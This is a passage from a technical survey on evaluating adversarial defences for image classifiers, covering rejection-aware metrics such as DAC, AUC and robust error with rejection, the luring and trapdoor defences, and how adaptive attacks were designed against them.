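In the adversarial training column, much of the 40% success rate is probably the network's ordinary error on clean images. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, and the first three attacks all score within one percentage point of each other. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by attacking only images that every tested network had classified correctly.

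Wang and colleagues gave every iterative attack ten steps, but VMI-FGSM computes several gradients per step, so by the standard of Suya and colleagues it had more running time than the momentum attack. Wang and colleagues also did not test combinations of attacks from different categories, such as VMI-FGSM with DIM, or GRA with several source models, and the strongest practical attack may well be such a combination.

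Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks for an attacker who can also query the target. These attacks either start a score-based search from the transferred image or use the target's outputs to improve the source models. A tester who has already run transfer and score-based attacks can try the first method with little extra work, by starting Square Attack from each transferred image that failed.

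## How should a defence that can reject inputs be scored?

Adversarial accuracy records only whether the label is right, which is not enough for a defence that can also flag suspicious inputs and refuse to classify them. With such a defence, an attacked image has four possible outcomes:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | the attack fails | the label was right, but the user gets no answer |
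| Labelled wrongly | the attack succeeds | the defence stops the error, but the user gets no answer |

An attacker who wants the system to act on a wrong label succeeds fully only when the classifier mislabels the input and the system accepts it. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, calls how often this happens the effective success rate. In one of its tests on CIFAR-10, this rate peaked at a moderate attack strength, presumably because larger changes fool the classifier more often but are easier to detect. A tester who always uses the full budget can therefore overrate a detector, and should also try smaller changes.

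### Adversarial accuracy and DAC

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020), in *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*, proposed a defence that compares the labels of two models. The model M stays hidden. The attacker can query only T, which is M with an extra network placed in front of it. The system flags an image when M and T disagree, and otherwise returns the label they share. For N attacked images x′ with true labels y, the adversarial accuracy of M (AC) and the detection adversarial accuracy (DAC) are

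AC = (1/N) Σ 1[ M(x′) = y ]

DAC = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[ M(x′) = T(x′) and M(x′) ≠ y ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. DAC subtracts only the images that are wrong and accepted, so it equals adversarial accuracy plus the share of images that are wrong but flagged.

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images. The classifier labels 300 correctly and 700 wrongly, and the detector flags 90 of the errors and accepts the other 610. Adversarial accuracy is 30%, DAC is 39% (300 correct labels plus 90 flagged errors), and the detector catches 13% of the errors.

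Each figure is misleading by itself. A reader who saw only the 30% would conclude that 70% of the attacks succeeded, when 61% did. A reader who saw only the 39% could think that the detector stops four attacks in ten, although most of that figure comes from the classifier. A reader who saw only the 13% could think that 87% of the attacks got through, because that figure leaves out the 300 images on which the classifier made no error.

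Even with all three figures, a reader cannot tell how many of the 300 correctly labelled images the detector flagged. If it flagged none, the system gave 300 right answers. But if the attack fooled T on every image, T disagreed with M on all 300, and the system flagged them all. It then refused 390 images and gave wrong answers on the other 610. DAC is 39% in both cases. Knowing the accuracy of T helps, because the system can return a correct label only when both models are right. Bernhard and colleagues report it alongside DAC.

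### What DAC leaves out

DAC also ignores clean images. A detector that flags every input is useless, but its DAC is 100% because it never accepts an error. Evaluations should therefore report DAC alongside the false positive rate and the share of clean images that the system both accepts and labels correctly.

Bernhard and colleagues give no false positive rate, but part of it follows from how often M and T are both right on clean images. When M is right and T is wrong, the system flags an image that M would have labelled correctly. (SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.)

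| Clean images | M is right | M and T are both right | M is right, but the system flags the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 96.9% | 2.2% |
| SVHN | 96.1% | 91.7% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 82.2% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 71.3% | 61.4% | 9.9% |

On CIFAR-10, T alone is right on another 3.1% of images, and the system flags those too. On the remaining 7.6%, both models are wrong and may or may not agree, so the system flags between 10.2% and 17.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

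Clean accuracy after rejection depends on whether the denominator includes rejected images. The system accepts and correctly labels 82.2% of all clean CIFAR-10 images, down from 89.3% for M alone. Among accepted images only, its accuracy is at least 91.5%, so the detector seems to have improved the classifier. Both figures are correct, but only the first reflects the correct classifications lost to rejection.

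*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a combined measure called end-to-end accuracy, which counts clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly, plus attacked images that it blocks. This penalises false alarms, but it doesn't count attacked images that the system accepts and labels correctly. The score also depends on the share of attacked images, so a detector that flags everything scores 50% if half the images are attacked and 90% if nine in ten are.

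### Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. *Learning to Verify* (2026) sets its threshold to reject 5% of clean images and then measures how many attacked images the detector flags.

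*MechAudit-40* (2026), which is about detecting attacks on language models, has stricter rules that would also suit image classifiers. It uses a false positive rate of 1%, chooses the threshold on separate data and fixes it before scoring any attacks in the final test. It allows results at 0.1% only if there are enough harmless inputs to measure such a low rate, since with 1,000 clean images, 0.1% means only one is rejected.

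Papers also use different denominators for the detection rate. *Provable Adversarial Detection* divides the number of detected images by the number of adversarial images, while *Learning to Verify* counts only attacks that fooled the classifier. In the example with 1,000 images, a detector that flagged the 300 correctly labelled images as well as the 90 errors would have a detection rate of 39% over all attacked images, but 13% over errors alone.

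The tester has to count, image by image, how many attacked images are both misclassified and accepted, because this share can't be worked out from separate figures for the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), for example, reports its detector's accuracy and its classifier's adversarial accuracy separately. If a classifier labels 30% of attacked images correctly and a detector flags 39%, the share that is wrong and accepted could be anywhere from 31%, if every flag falls on an error, to 61%, if the detector flags all the correctly labelled images.

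Precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, depends on how common attacks are. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean images has a precision of about 95% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If one input in a thousand is an attack, its precision falls to less than 2%. *MechAudit-40* therefore requires claims about real use to include precision at the expected frequency of attacks and the number of false alarms per 10,000 harmless inputs.

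### Area under the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5.

Recent detection papers often report AUC. It is the main measure in *GraphRectify*, and *NCCR* (2025) uses it to compare detectors. *AEGIS* (2026), which classifies images as clean or as one of five types of attack, reports AUC, overall accuracy and how well the detector's confidence matches its accuracy.

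AUC has a weakness as a measure because it includes thresholds nobody would use. Suppose one detector gives half of all attacked images higher scores than any clean image, and gives the other half the same spread of scores as clean images. Its AUC is 0.75, and it catches about half of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. A second detector gives every attacked image a score above 90% of the clean images and below the other 10%. Its AUC is higher, at 0.90, but it catches nothing until the threshold is low enough to reject a tenth of all clean images, so it is useless to anyone who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

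*Learning to Verify* reports an AUC of 81.66% under a PGD attack aimed at its detector, yet 53.80% of the attacks got past the detector. A version trained without such attacks had an AUC of 0.98%, so it almost always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

### Robust error with rejection

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines an error rate that covers clean and attacked images together. Write f(x) = ⊥ when the system rejects x. The robust risk with detection is

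R = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1[ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ ] ]

An image counts as safe only if the system accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. A detector that rejects every input therefore has an error of 100%. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) counts errors the same way.

If the system in the example had labelled all 1,000 clean images correctly but flagged 50 of them, its measured error would be between 61% and 66%, depending on how many of those 50 were also among the 610 that were misclassified and accepted under attack. As with adversarial accuracy, an attack can give only a lower bound on the true error.

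Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, use a related measure. Their method, CCAT, trains a network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, and then rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. They set the threshold on 1,000 held-out clean images so that the system accepts at least 99% of those it labels correctly. Their robust error with rejection is

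accepted errors / accepted images

The score is a ratio. The denominator counts the images for which the system accepts the clean or the attacked version, and the numerator counts those for which an accepted version has a wrong label. This ratio is meaningful only with a strict threshold. If a system rejected everything, both counts would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

Stutz and colleagues leave AUC out of their main results because a system that rejects many correctly labelled clean images is unacceptable, however well it separates clean from adversarial images overall. Their supplementary tests on SVHN, with ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, show how far AUC can diverge from the measure used in the main results. The parameter ρ controls how quickly the training target loses confidence as the perturbation grows.

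| Training | AUC | Robust error with rejection | Robust error without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| CCAT, ρ = 1 | 0.74 | 43.0% | 82.4% |
| CCAT, ρ = 6 | 0.64 | 32.8% | 72.1% |
| CCAT, ρ = 10 | 0.67 | 38.5% | 91.0% |

Choosing among the three versions of CCAT by highest AUC would select the one with the highest robust error. The last column shows that CCAT relies heavily on rejection, while the adversarially trained network gains only two percentage points from it. Papers in this area also use different terms. Stutz and colleagues treat clean images as the "positives", so their false positive rate is the share of attacks that the system accepts, which most detection papers would call missed attacks.

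Combining several attacks matters even more when the defence can reject inputs, because an attack has to produce a wrong label and avoid rejection on the same image. For each SVHN image, Stutz and colleagues kept the most confident adversarial example from seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. CCAT's robust error was 39.1% by this measure and 23.6% under the best single run. For adversarial training, the figures were much closer, at 56.0% and 52.1%.

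A high average detection rate does not rule out rare misses that an attacker could exploit. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) considers a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. An attacker with a copy of the detector could generate a few thousand adversarial images, discard those the detector flags and submit the few that pass.

### Comparing detectors with classifiers

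Many papers report only separate rates for the detector and the classifier. Tramèr converts these into a rough upper limit on the claimed risk:

R ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images

For one CIFAR-10 detector with an l2 budget of 4, the paper's error rates were 20%, 19% and 5%. These add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The implied accuracy may be higher, because one image can count towards several of these errors. A single AUC figure gives no useful lower bound on robust accuracy.

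Tramèr also proves that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2. Given an image within ε/2 of a clean one, the classifier runs the detector on it and returns the label if the detector accepts the image. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within another ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If the detector is robust on the clean image, such an image exists, because the clean image itself is within ε/2. Any accepted image in the search range is at most ε from the clean one, so its label must be correct. The search would be far too slow for practical use, but it needs no extra training data.

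The CIFAR-10 detector's results would therefore imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Of 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. These claims could be true, since a slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. But most of the detectors had not been tested against attacks designed for them, so the claims are more likely to be overestimates.

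### When rejection is what the attacker wants

None of these measures penalises a defence for rejecting attacked images, but rejection can cause harm. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to step in. In access control, rejection can be the safer choice. *When Not to Classify* (2017) treats letting in an intruder as much worse than turning away a legitimate user.

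Attackers can also try to get inputs rejected. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), repeated false alarms can slow a security system down or trigger harmful responses, such as wiping important data. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers that makes the detector raise an alarm while the label stays correct. Human moderators then waste time checking correctly classified posts and may stop trusting the detector. DAC would count each successful attack of this kind in the defence's favour.

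The simplest correction is to penalise each rejection. *ATRO* (2020), which deals with two-class problems, sets a penalty of 1 for an accepted error and c for a rejection. If c is 0, the system can reject everything without penalty. If c is at least ½, rejecting an input never lowers the expected penalty, since a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. In the example with 1,000 images, DAC is the same whether the detector flags only errors or also flags the 300 correctly labelled images, but the average penalty rises from 0.61 + 0.09c to 0.61 + 0.39c.

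Chen and colleagues make the penalty for rejection depend on the size of the change. They argue that a system should be able to label an image with a tiny change, but that rejection may be the best response to a large one. They choose a fraction α of the budget ε and count both rejections and wrong labels as errors for changes up to αε. For larger changes, up to ε, they count only wrong labels on accepted inputs. With α = 0 this is the risk that Tramèr defines, and with α = 1 it is ordinary robust error, in which every rejection is a failure. Plotting the error for all values of α lets readers weigh rejections against wrong labels for their own application.

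The table gives the losses of three defences on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The first rejects inputs on which an adversarially trained network has low confidence. The third, CPR, uses PGD to search a small region around each input and rejects the input if the predicted label changes. In the last column, the loss for rejecting an input perturbed by r is (1 − r/ε)², which falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 when r = ε.

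| Defence | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | Gradually falling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.133 |

CCAT's error rises from 17% to 100% when rejecting an image changed by up to 0.03 counts as a failure. With a larger budget of 0.4, Chen and colleagues found that CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. Yet for 99.30% of test images, it rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering could have done so on almost every image, with a change far too small to justify a rejection.

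CPR has the lowest loss in the first three columns, but the plain confidence threshold beats it in the last. Chen and colleagues explain that MNIST images with small changes are easy to label correctly, and that CPR tends to reject images with large changes, which still adds some loss under the gradual rule. Which defence is better therefore depends on how much a rejection harms the user.

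## What did all three attacks show about the luring defence?

Bernhard and colleagues tested their luring defence with SPSA, ECO and momentum attacks, and reported adversarial accuracy and DAC. The three attacks gave very different results, which makes the defence a useful case for comparing them.

### A decoy in front of the classifier

The defence places a second network, P, in front of an already trained classifier, M. P takes an image and returns another image, which M classifies. The combined model is T(x) = M(P(x)). Training changes only P, and the training images need no labels because P learns from M's outputs.

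On clean images, T should give the same label as M. On an adversarial example built against T, the two labels should differ. Ideally for the defender, M still gives the right label and the attack fools only the decoy, T.

P pursues both aims by changing the order in which T ranks the classes. Write α for the class that M predicts, β for M's second choice, and hᵢ(x) for the logit that T gives class i. The loss, as given by Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2021), in *Luring Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks*, is

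L = −λ [ h_α(x) − h_β(x) ] + max( 0, h_c(x) − h_α(x) )

where c is T's highest-ranked class other than α. (The original defines c as T's second-highest class, which is the same thing whenever T predicts α.) The first term falls as T puts more distance between M's first and second choices. The second term is zero while T predicts α, and grows with the lead of any class that overtakes it. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

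Suppose M gives a photograph the logits 8 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for truck, so α is cat and β is dog. The table shows the loss for three possible versions of T, with λ = 1.

| T's logits for cat, dog, truck | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 1 (P changes nothing) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 8, 0, 6 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 6, −3, 7 | −9 | 1 | −8 |

The defender wants the second version. T still gives cat the highest score, but truck is now second, only 2 behind. An attacker who follows T's scores will probably push the image towards truck. In M, truck is 7 behind cat, so a similar push leaves cat well ahead. M is more vulnerable to a push towards dog, but T's scores now lead the attacker away from dog.

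The third version has the same loss, although T now gives the wrong label. With λ above 1, training would lead to it rather than the second. A stronger lure can therefore reduce agreement on clean images.

Bernhard and colleagues explain the effect in terms of features, which are quantities computed from an image that help to predict its class. A feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can make it evidence against the right class. T computes the same features as M, but on an image that P has altered. The attacker looks for a perturbation that changes f(P(x)), where f is one of these features, but the same perturbation may hardly change f(x), which is what M computes.

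The loss controls the logits on the training images and affects how M and T behave on perturbed images only indirectly. Because it includes no attack or measure of transfer, attacks are the only way to test how well it works.

### Two uses of the lure

One use of the luring defence is to protect a hidden model, M. The defender lets outsiders query T and runs M where they cannot reach it. The attacker builds adversarial examples on T and hopes they also fool M, so the relevant measure is M's adversarial accuracy.

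The other use is as a detector that rejects an input when M and T disagree, for which DAC is the relevant measure. In both uses, Bernhard and colleagues assume that the attacker can query T but not M.

### The tests on SVHN

For each dataset, Bernhard and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images. They ran SPSA for 100 iterations with batches of 128, and gave ECO 20,000 queries per image without letting it stop early. They also ran four variants of the momentum attack and reported the most effective one. For every attack, they chose the settings that lowered M's accuracy and DAC the most.

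All three attacks used only T to craft images, which M then classified. SPSA and ECO normally get feedback from the model they target, so this setup made them transfer attacks. The momentum attacks went beyond the stated threat model because they used T's gradients. Bernhard and colleagues included them to make the test stricter and to anticipate better gradient-free attacks. This was sensible because an attacker with enough queries can estimate T's gradients from its scores and apply the momentum update to the estimates.

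These are the results on SVHN, the house-number images, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Budget ε | Accuracy of T | Accuracy of M | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.03 | 0% | 96% | 97% |
| SPSA | 0.06 | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| SPSA | 0.08 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| ECO | 0.03 | 20% | 97% | 98% |
| ECO | 0.06 | 10% | 86% | 88% |
| ECO | 0.08 | 9% | 84% | 86% |
| Momentum, strongest variant | 0.03 | 11% | 81% | 87% |
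| Momentum, strongest variant | 0.06 | 0% | 58% | 71% |
| Momentum, strongest variant | 0.08 | 0% | 48% | 67% |

A tester who had only the SPSA results would have reported a nearly perfect defence. At the largest budget, the system accepted and mislabelled 4% of the images under SPSA, 14% under ECO and 33% under the momentum attack. The detector also catches fewer errors than DAC suggests. Under the momentum attack at ε = 0.08, M mislabelled 52% of the images and the system flagged 19%, so comparing M with T caught a little over a third of M's errors.

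### Why the score-based attacks flattered the defence

An attack's success against T did not predict its success against M. SPSA fooled T, its source, on every image at every budget, so its failure against M was not due to weakness against T. ECO was weaker against T, leaving T with 9% accuracy at ε = 0.08, but its images fooled M more often than SPSA's did.

Both score-based attacks use T's scores to find perturbations that raise T's error, and P was trained to make such perturbations ineffective against M. The momentum attacks also rely on T, but they favour directions that persist from step to step, and some variants search for perturbations that still work after the image is resized or shifted. These perturbations depend less on the peculiarities of P.

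A tester could have spotted a warning sign in the SPSA results alone. Raising ε from 0.03 to 0.08 lowered M's accuracy by only two percentage points, although a budget more than two and a half times as large should make errors much easier to cause. Athalye and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of masked gradients. Here, T's gradients were useful for fooling T but of little use for fooling M.

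SPSA's settings may also have limited its transfer. With only 128 directions per step, its gradient estimates were mostly error. Such noise may not prevent an attack on T, but it uses some of the budget on pixel changes that have no effect on M. Using as many directions as Uesato and colleagues did might have improved transfer, though nothing suggests that it would have closed the 46-percentage-point gap with the momentum attack.

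Even the momentum figures are upper bounds on accuracy. They appear to be the lowest accuracy under any single variant, and accuracy could be lower if an image counted as correct only when the model classified it correctly under all four variants.

### The same classifier behind other decoys

Any network placed in front of M might make attacks transfer less well, whatever loss it was trained with. To isolate the effect of the luring loss, Bernhard and colleagues built three other decoys. For Stack, they retrained the whole combination of P and M with ordinary cross-entropy. For Auto, P was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. For C_E, they trained P to make the combined model's probabilities match M's. They then attacked each combination and tested the resulting images on M. The table gives M's accuracy on SVHN at ε = 0.08.

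| Source model | SPSA | ECO | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Auto | 6% | 9% | 1% |
| C_E | 23% | 29% | 6% |
| Luring | 94% | 84% | 48% |

The luring loss protects M better than an extra network alone does. The most direct comparison is with C_E, which also trains P to imitate M but doesn't change the ranking of the classes. Under the momentum attack, M kept 48% accuracy with luring and 6% with C_E.

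M is the same network in every row, and attacks built on Auto left it with 1% accuracy. M therefore has adversarial examples within ε of nearly every image, and its robust accuracy is at most 1%. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues, M's obscurity to SPSA run on the luring model is at least 93 percentage points. P made M's errors harder to find using T, but it did not remove them and was never meant to.

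An outsider couldn't build Auto or C_E exactly, because both contain M. The retrained Stack model may be closer to what an outsider could make, but it is unclear from the paper whether that model's training started from M's weights.

### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and adversarial training

The lure was much less effective on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. Bernhard and colleagues report that under momentum attacks at ε = 0.03, M's accuracy was 30% and the system's DAC was 39% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81% and 87% on SVHN. The system therefore accepted a wrong label for 61% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the detector caught only 13% of M's errors.

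For ImageNet, they used MobileNetV2, a compact network, and compared luring with C_E under the strongest momentum variant:

| Budget ε | M, with C_E | DAC, with C_E | M, with luring | DAC, with luring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 23% | 35% | 40% | 55% |
| 5/255 | 15% | 25% | 28% | 43% |
| 6/255 | 8% | 18% | 18% | 33% |

Luring helps at every budget, so its effect is not confined to small images. But its advantage in M's accuracy shrinks from 17 percentage points to 10 as the budget grows, and at 6/255 the system accepts a wrong label for two in three attacked images. These budgets are also small, since 6/255 is about 0.024, less than the smallest budget in the SVHN tests.

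On CIFAR-10, M kept 30% of its correct labels against attackers who could not see it at all. The network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained kept just over half of its correct labels under white-box PGD at almost the same budget. The networks and attacks differ, but the attackers' lack of access should have favoured M.

The two defences differ less on clean images. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points in Mądry and colleagues' experiment. On CIFAR-10, the luring detector withholds a correct label from 7.1% of images. A refusal may do less harm than a wrong label, and in the hidden-model use M loses no clean accuracy. P is also convenient because the defender can add it to a finished classifier. Still, adversarial training protected more of the correct labels against these attacks, with a similar loss on clean images.

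Bernhard and colleagues describe luring as compatible with existing white-box defences, and it can also be combined with adversarial training. That seems a better use of it, because if M is adversarially trained, fewer errors lie within the budget and an attacker who gets past the lure has less to exploit.

### What agreement costs on clean images

The 7.1% is the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that M labels correctly and T does not. M is right on 89.3% of the images and both are right on 82.2%, so T mislabels about one in thirteen of the images M gets right.

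The system rejects 10.2% to 17.8% of clean images. Some of these rejections are useful because they prevent an error by M, but M had labelled between 40% and 70% of the rejected images correctly.

A false positive rate above 10% is high for a detector, more than twice the 5% at which many papers report their results. The operator can't lower it by adjusting a threshold, as with most detectors, because this one only checks whether M and T agree. Training P again with a smaller λ should reduce the disagreements but also weaken the lure.

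DAC doesn't penalise the rejection of clean images, and starting the attacks from correctly classified images also hides this problem. Tramèr's measure counts a rejected clean image as an error. By that measure, the detector handles at most 35% of all CIFAR-10 test images safely under the momentum attack at ε = 0.03 (39% of the 89.3% that M classifies correctly). The true share may be several points lower, depending on how many of those correctly classified images the system rejects before any attack.

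### Would an attacker who knew gain nothing?

Bernhard and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew about the lure would gain nothing, because the attacker can query only T and M stays hidden. They did not test this argument with an experiment. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried attacks adapted to them, and an untested argument is weaker evidence than those designers had.

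The argument fits the hidden-model use better than the detection use, because a detector's responses let an attacker query M indirectly. When the system returns a label, M and T agree on it, so the attacker learns M's label. When the system rejects an input and the attacker can also get T's label, the attacker learns that M's label is different.

An attack that needs only labels, such as the Boundary Attack, could exploit this. It could start from an easily found photograph of another class that the system accepts, and keep only steps towards the original at which the system still returns a wrong label. Every image it kept would fool both M and T, so the detector would not help. The attack would succeed if it came within ε of the original before running out of queries. The luring paper did not test the Boundary Attack.

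A cruder attacker could build several adversarial versions of each image and submit them until the system accepted one with a wrong label. On SVHN at ε = 0.08, the strongest momentum variant succeeds on 33% of images. If four such attacks succeeded independently, at least one would work on 80% of images. Attacks on the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but more attempts can only help the attacker. A system could block users who cause too many rejections, but with a false positive rate above 10%, it would also block some honest users.

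Another attacker could ignore T and build adversarial examples on an independent source model, trained on similar data or downloaded. The lure would not affect this attacker, because it works only on those who follow T's scores or gradients. The paper did not test this attacker either.

In the hidden-model use, M would then face transfer attacks as any ordinary classifier does. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models and found that attackers do better when source and target are both defended or both undefended. M has had no adversarial training of its own, so the best source for attacking it is an ordinary undefended network, the easiest kind to obtain. Success isn't certain, because transfer between independently trained networks varies widely, but the results with Stack, Auto and C_E show that M has errors to find.

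*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) treats an attacker who transfers attacks from public models as the most practical one to defend against. It tests defences with 11 attack algorithms and 24 public models. On ImageNet, the strongest of these attacks left the best adversarially trained network with 36% accuracy, while the paper's own defence, designed for this setting, kept 62%. If a classifier's only protection is a decoy that the attacker bypasses, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do as well as either.

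Detection gives the luring defence a better chance against an independent source, because the attack succeeds only if M and T give the same wrong label. In the cat photograph example, a perturbation from an independent source might change M's label to dog while T, with its altered ranking, labels it truck, so the system would reject the image. The attacker could respond by aiming for one chosen label and combining T's scores with the independent source, which would stand in for M. Aiming for a chosen label makes transfer harder, so the outcome is difficult to predict without running the attack.

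### Trapdoors, an earlier decoy

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on the luring defence, but there are several on the most similar defence, known as the trapdoor or honeypot defence. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) trains a classifier to give a chosen label to any image containing a certain pattern, such as a few small squares. The pattern creates a shortcut to the wrong label, and attacks tend to find this shortcut before the network's natural errors. The defender records how the network's neurons respond to the pattern and flags any input that causes a similar response.

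The trapdoor and luring defences both lead the attacker towards a planted weakness. The trapdoor is in the working classifier, and the attacker can have a full copy of that classifier as long as the detector stays secret. In luring, the weakness is in T, and M itself must stay secret.

In the first results for trapdoors, with a trapdoor for every class and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each of six attacks on CIFAR-10, and 100% of those from PGD and SPSA. As with luring, SPSA made the defence look perfect, because the scores lead it to the trapdoor as readily as the gradients lead PGD there.

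Shan and colleagues also tested attacks built on a model without the trapdoor. On a traffic-sign classifier, they removed the trapdoor from a copy and attacked the copy. The detector caught only 7.42% of the resulting images, because the copy had no trapdoor to lure the attack, but the classifier was still protected because the images rarely fooled it. When they attacked the original clean model instead, at most 3% of the images produced the intended label on the trapdoored one.

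When Bernhard and colleagues compared the two defences, they found the opposite: attacks transferred well from a clean model to its trapdoored version. The attacker's goal may explain the difference. Shan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced one chosen wrong label, and attacks that can succeed with any wrong label transfer far more easily. If transfer is high, an attacker can avoid the trapdoor by building examples on another model. This is essentially the independent-source attack that Bernhard and colleagues did not try on their own defence.

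Attackers who knew how trapdoors worked weakened the defence far more. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0% at a false positive rate of 10%, within the original perturbation budget. This took him two and a half hours from first seeing the code. Shan and colleagues confirmed in their final paper that his attacks break the basic version, and proposed comparing only a random selection of neurons each time. On MNIST, using 5% of the neurons lowered the success rate of one of his attacks from nearly 90% to 40%.

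Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) also broke the repaired defence. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, they attacked it on CIFAR-10 with the random selection of neurons in place. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 2% in the designers' own tests and 100% with the new attack. The designers confirmed that the new images evaded their detector. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claims in its entry on trapdoors, including accurate detection of PGD and robustness to adaptive attacks.

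## What changes when the attacker knows the defence?

None of the attacks on the luring defence was designed to get round the lure. Testers build an adaptive attack against a particular defence, using everything known about how it works. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The attacks that broke the thirteen defences examined in the paper used only techniques already well known, so the original testers had the tools they needed but used them badly.

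### Building an attack for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues begin by reading each defence's paper and code for reasons existing attacks might have failed. A defence often has several parts, and only one or two of them may be stopping the attack. The tester can find out which by removing parts and attacking what is left. One of the thirteen defences passed its outputs through the function log(exp(y)). Mathematically the result is always y, but computing it made the gradients unstable. Removing the function was enough to break the defence.

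The tester then needs a loss for which a better value always means the attack is closer to its goal. This is easy to get wrong. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a defence from 2020, gives each class its own detector. An ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The designers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, but that score could come from a detector for a different label from the one the classifier chose.

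If the classifier now labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, only the dog detector can accept the image, but the attack may be raising the truck detector's score. The loss then keeps improving while the system still rejects the image. Even finding the best possible value of this loss might not produce an image that the system accepts.

Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class t at a time. Writing z for the classifier's logits and h for the detectors' scores, they maximised

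L(x′, t) = z_t(x′) − max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′), until t leads by a small margin

L(x′, t) = h_t(x′), after that

They ran this attack for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With 5% of clean images rejected, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%. Longer runs and ten restarts lowered it by only about one more point, which suggests that 11% is close to the true robust accuracy.

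They also recommend keeping the attack as simple as possible, because a tester can more easily work out why a simple attack failed. The detector in Turning a Weakness into a Strength (2019) illustrates how complexity can hide problems. It accepts an image only if random noise hardly changes the prediction and a short gradient attack can still change the label. A typical adversarial example fails one of these checks. If it lies just past the decision boundary, noise changes the prediction, and if it lies far past the boundary, the short attack can't move it back across.

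The detector's designers tried to pass both checks with an attack that used a sum of four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term outweighed the rest. They also noticed that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss, although success rates with the two losses usually differ by only a few percentage points. The code used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so the attack barely changed the image whenever cross-entropy was nearly flat.

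Their replacement uses ordinary PGD, without a combined loss, to make an adversarial example far past the boundary, then searches the straight line back to the original image for a point that passes both checks. This brought the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

### Attacks on detectors

An attacker facing a detector must get the image mislabelled without getting it flagged. The obvious approach is to add these two goals together in a single objective. Uesato and colleagues did this against a detector that flags images to which PixelCNN, a generative model, assigns a low probability.

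They measured improbability in bits per pixel value, where a higher number means a less probable image. Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.02 bits. A threshold of 4.68 flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of PGD examples at ε = 8. They then changed the attack to minimise

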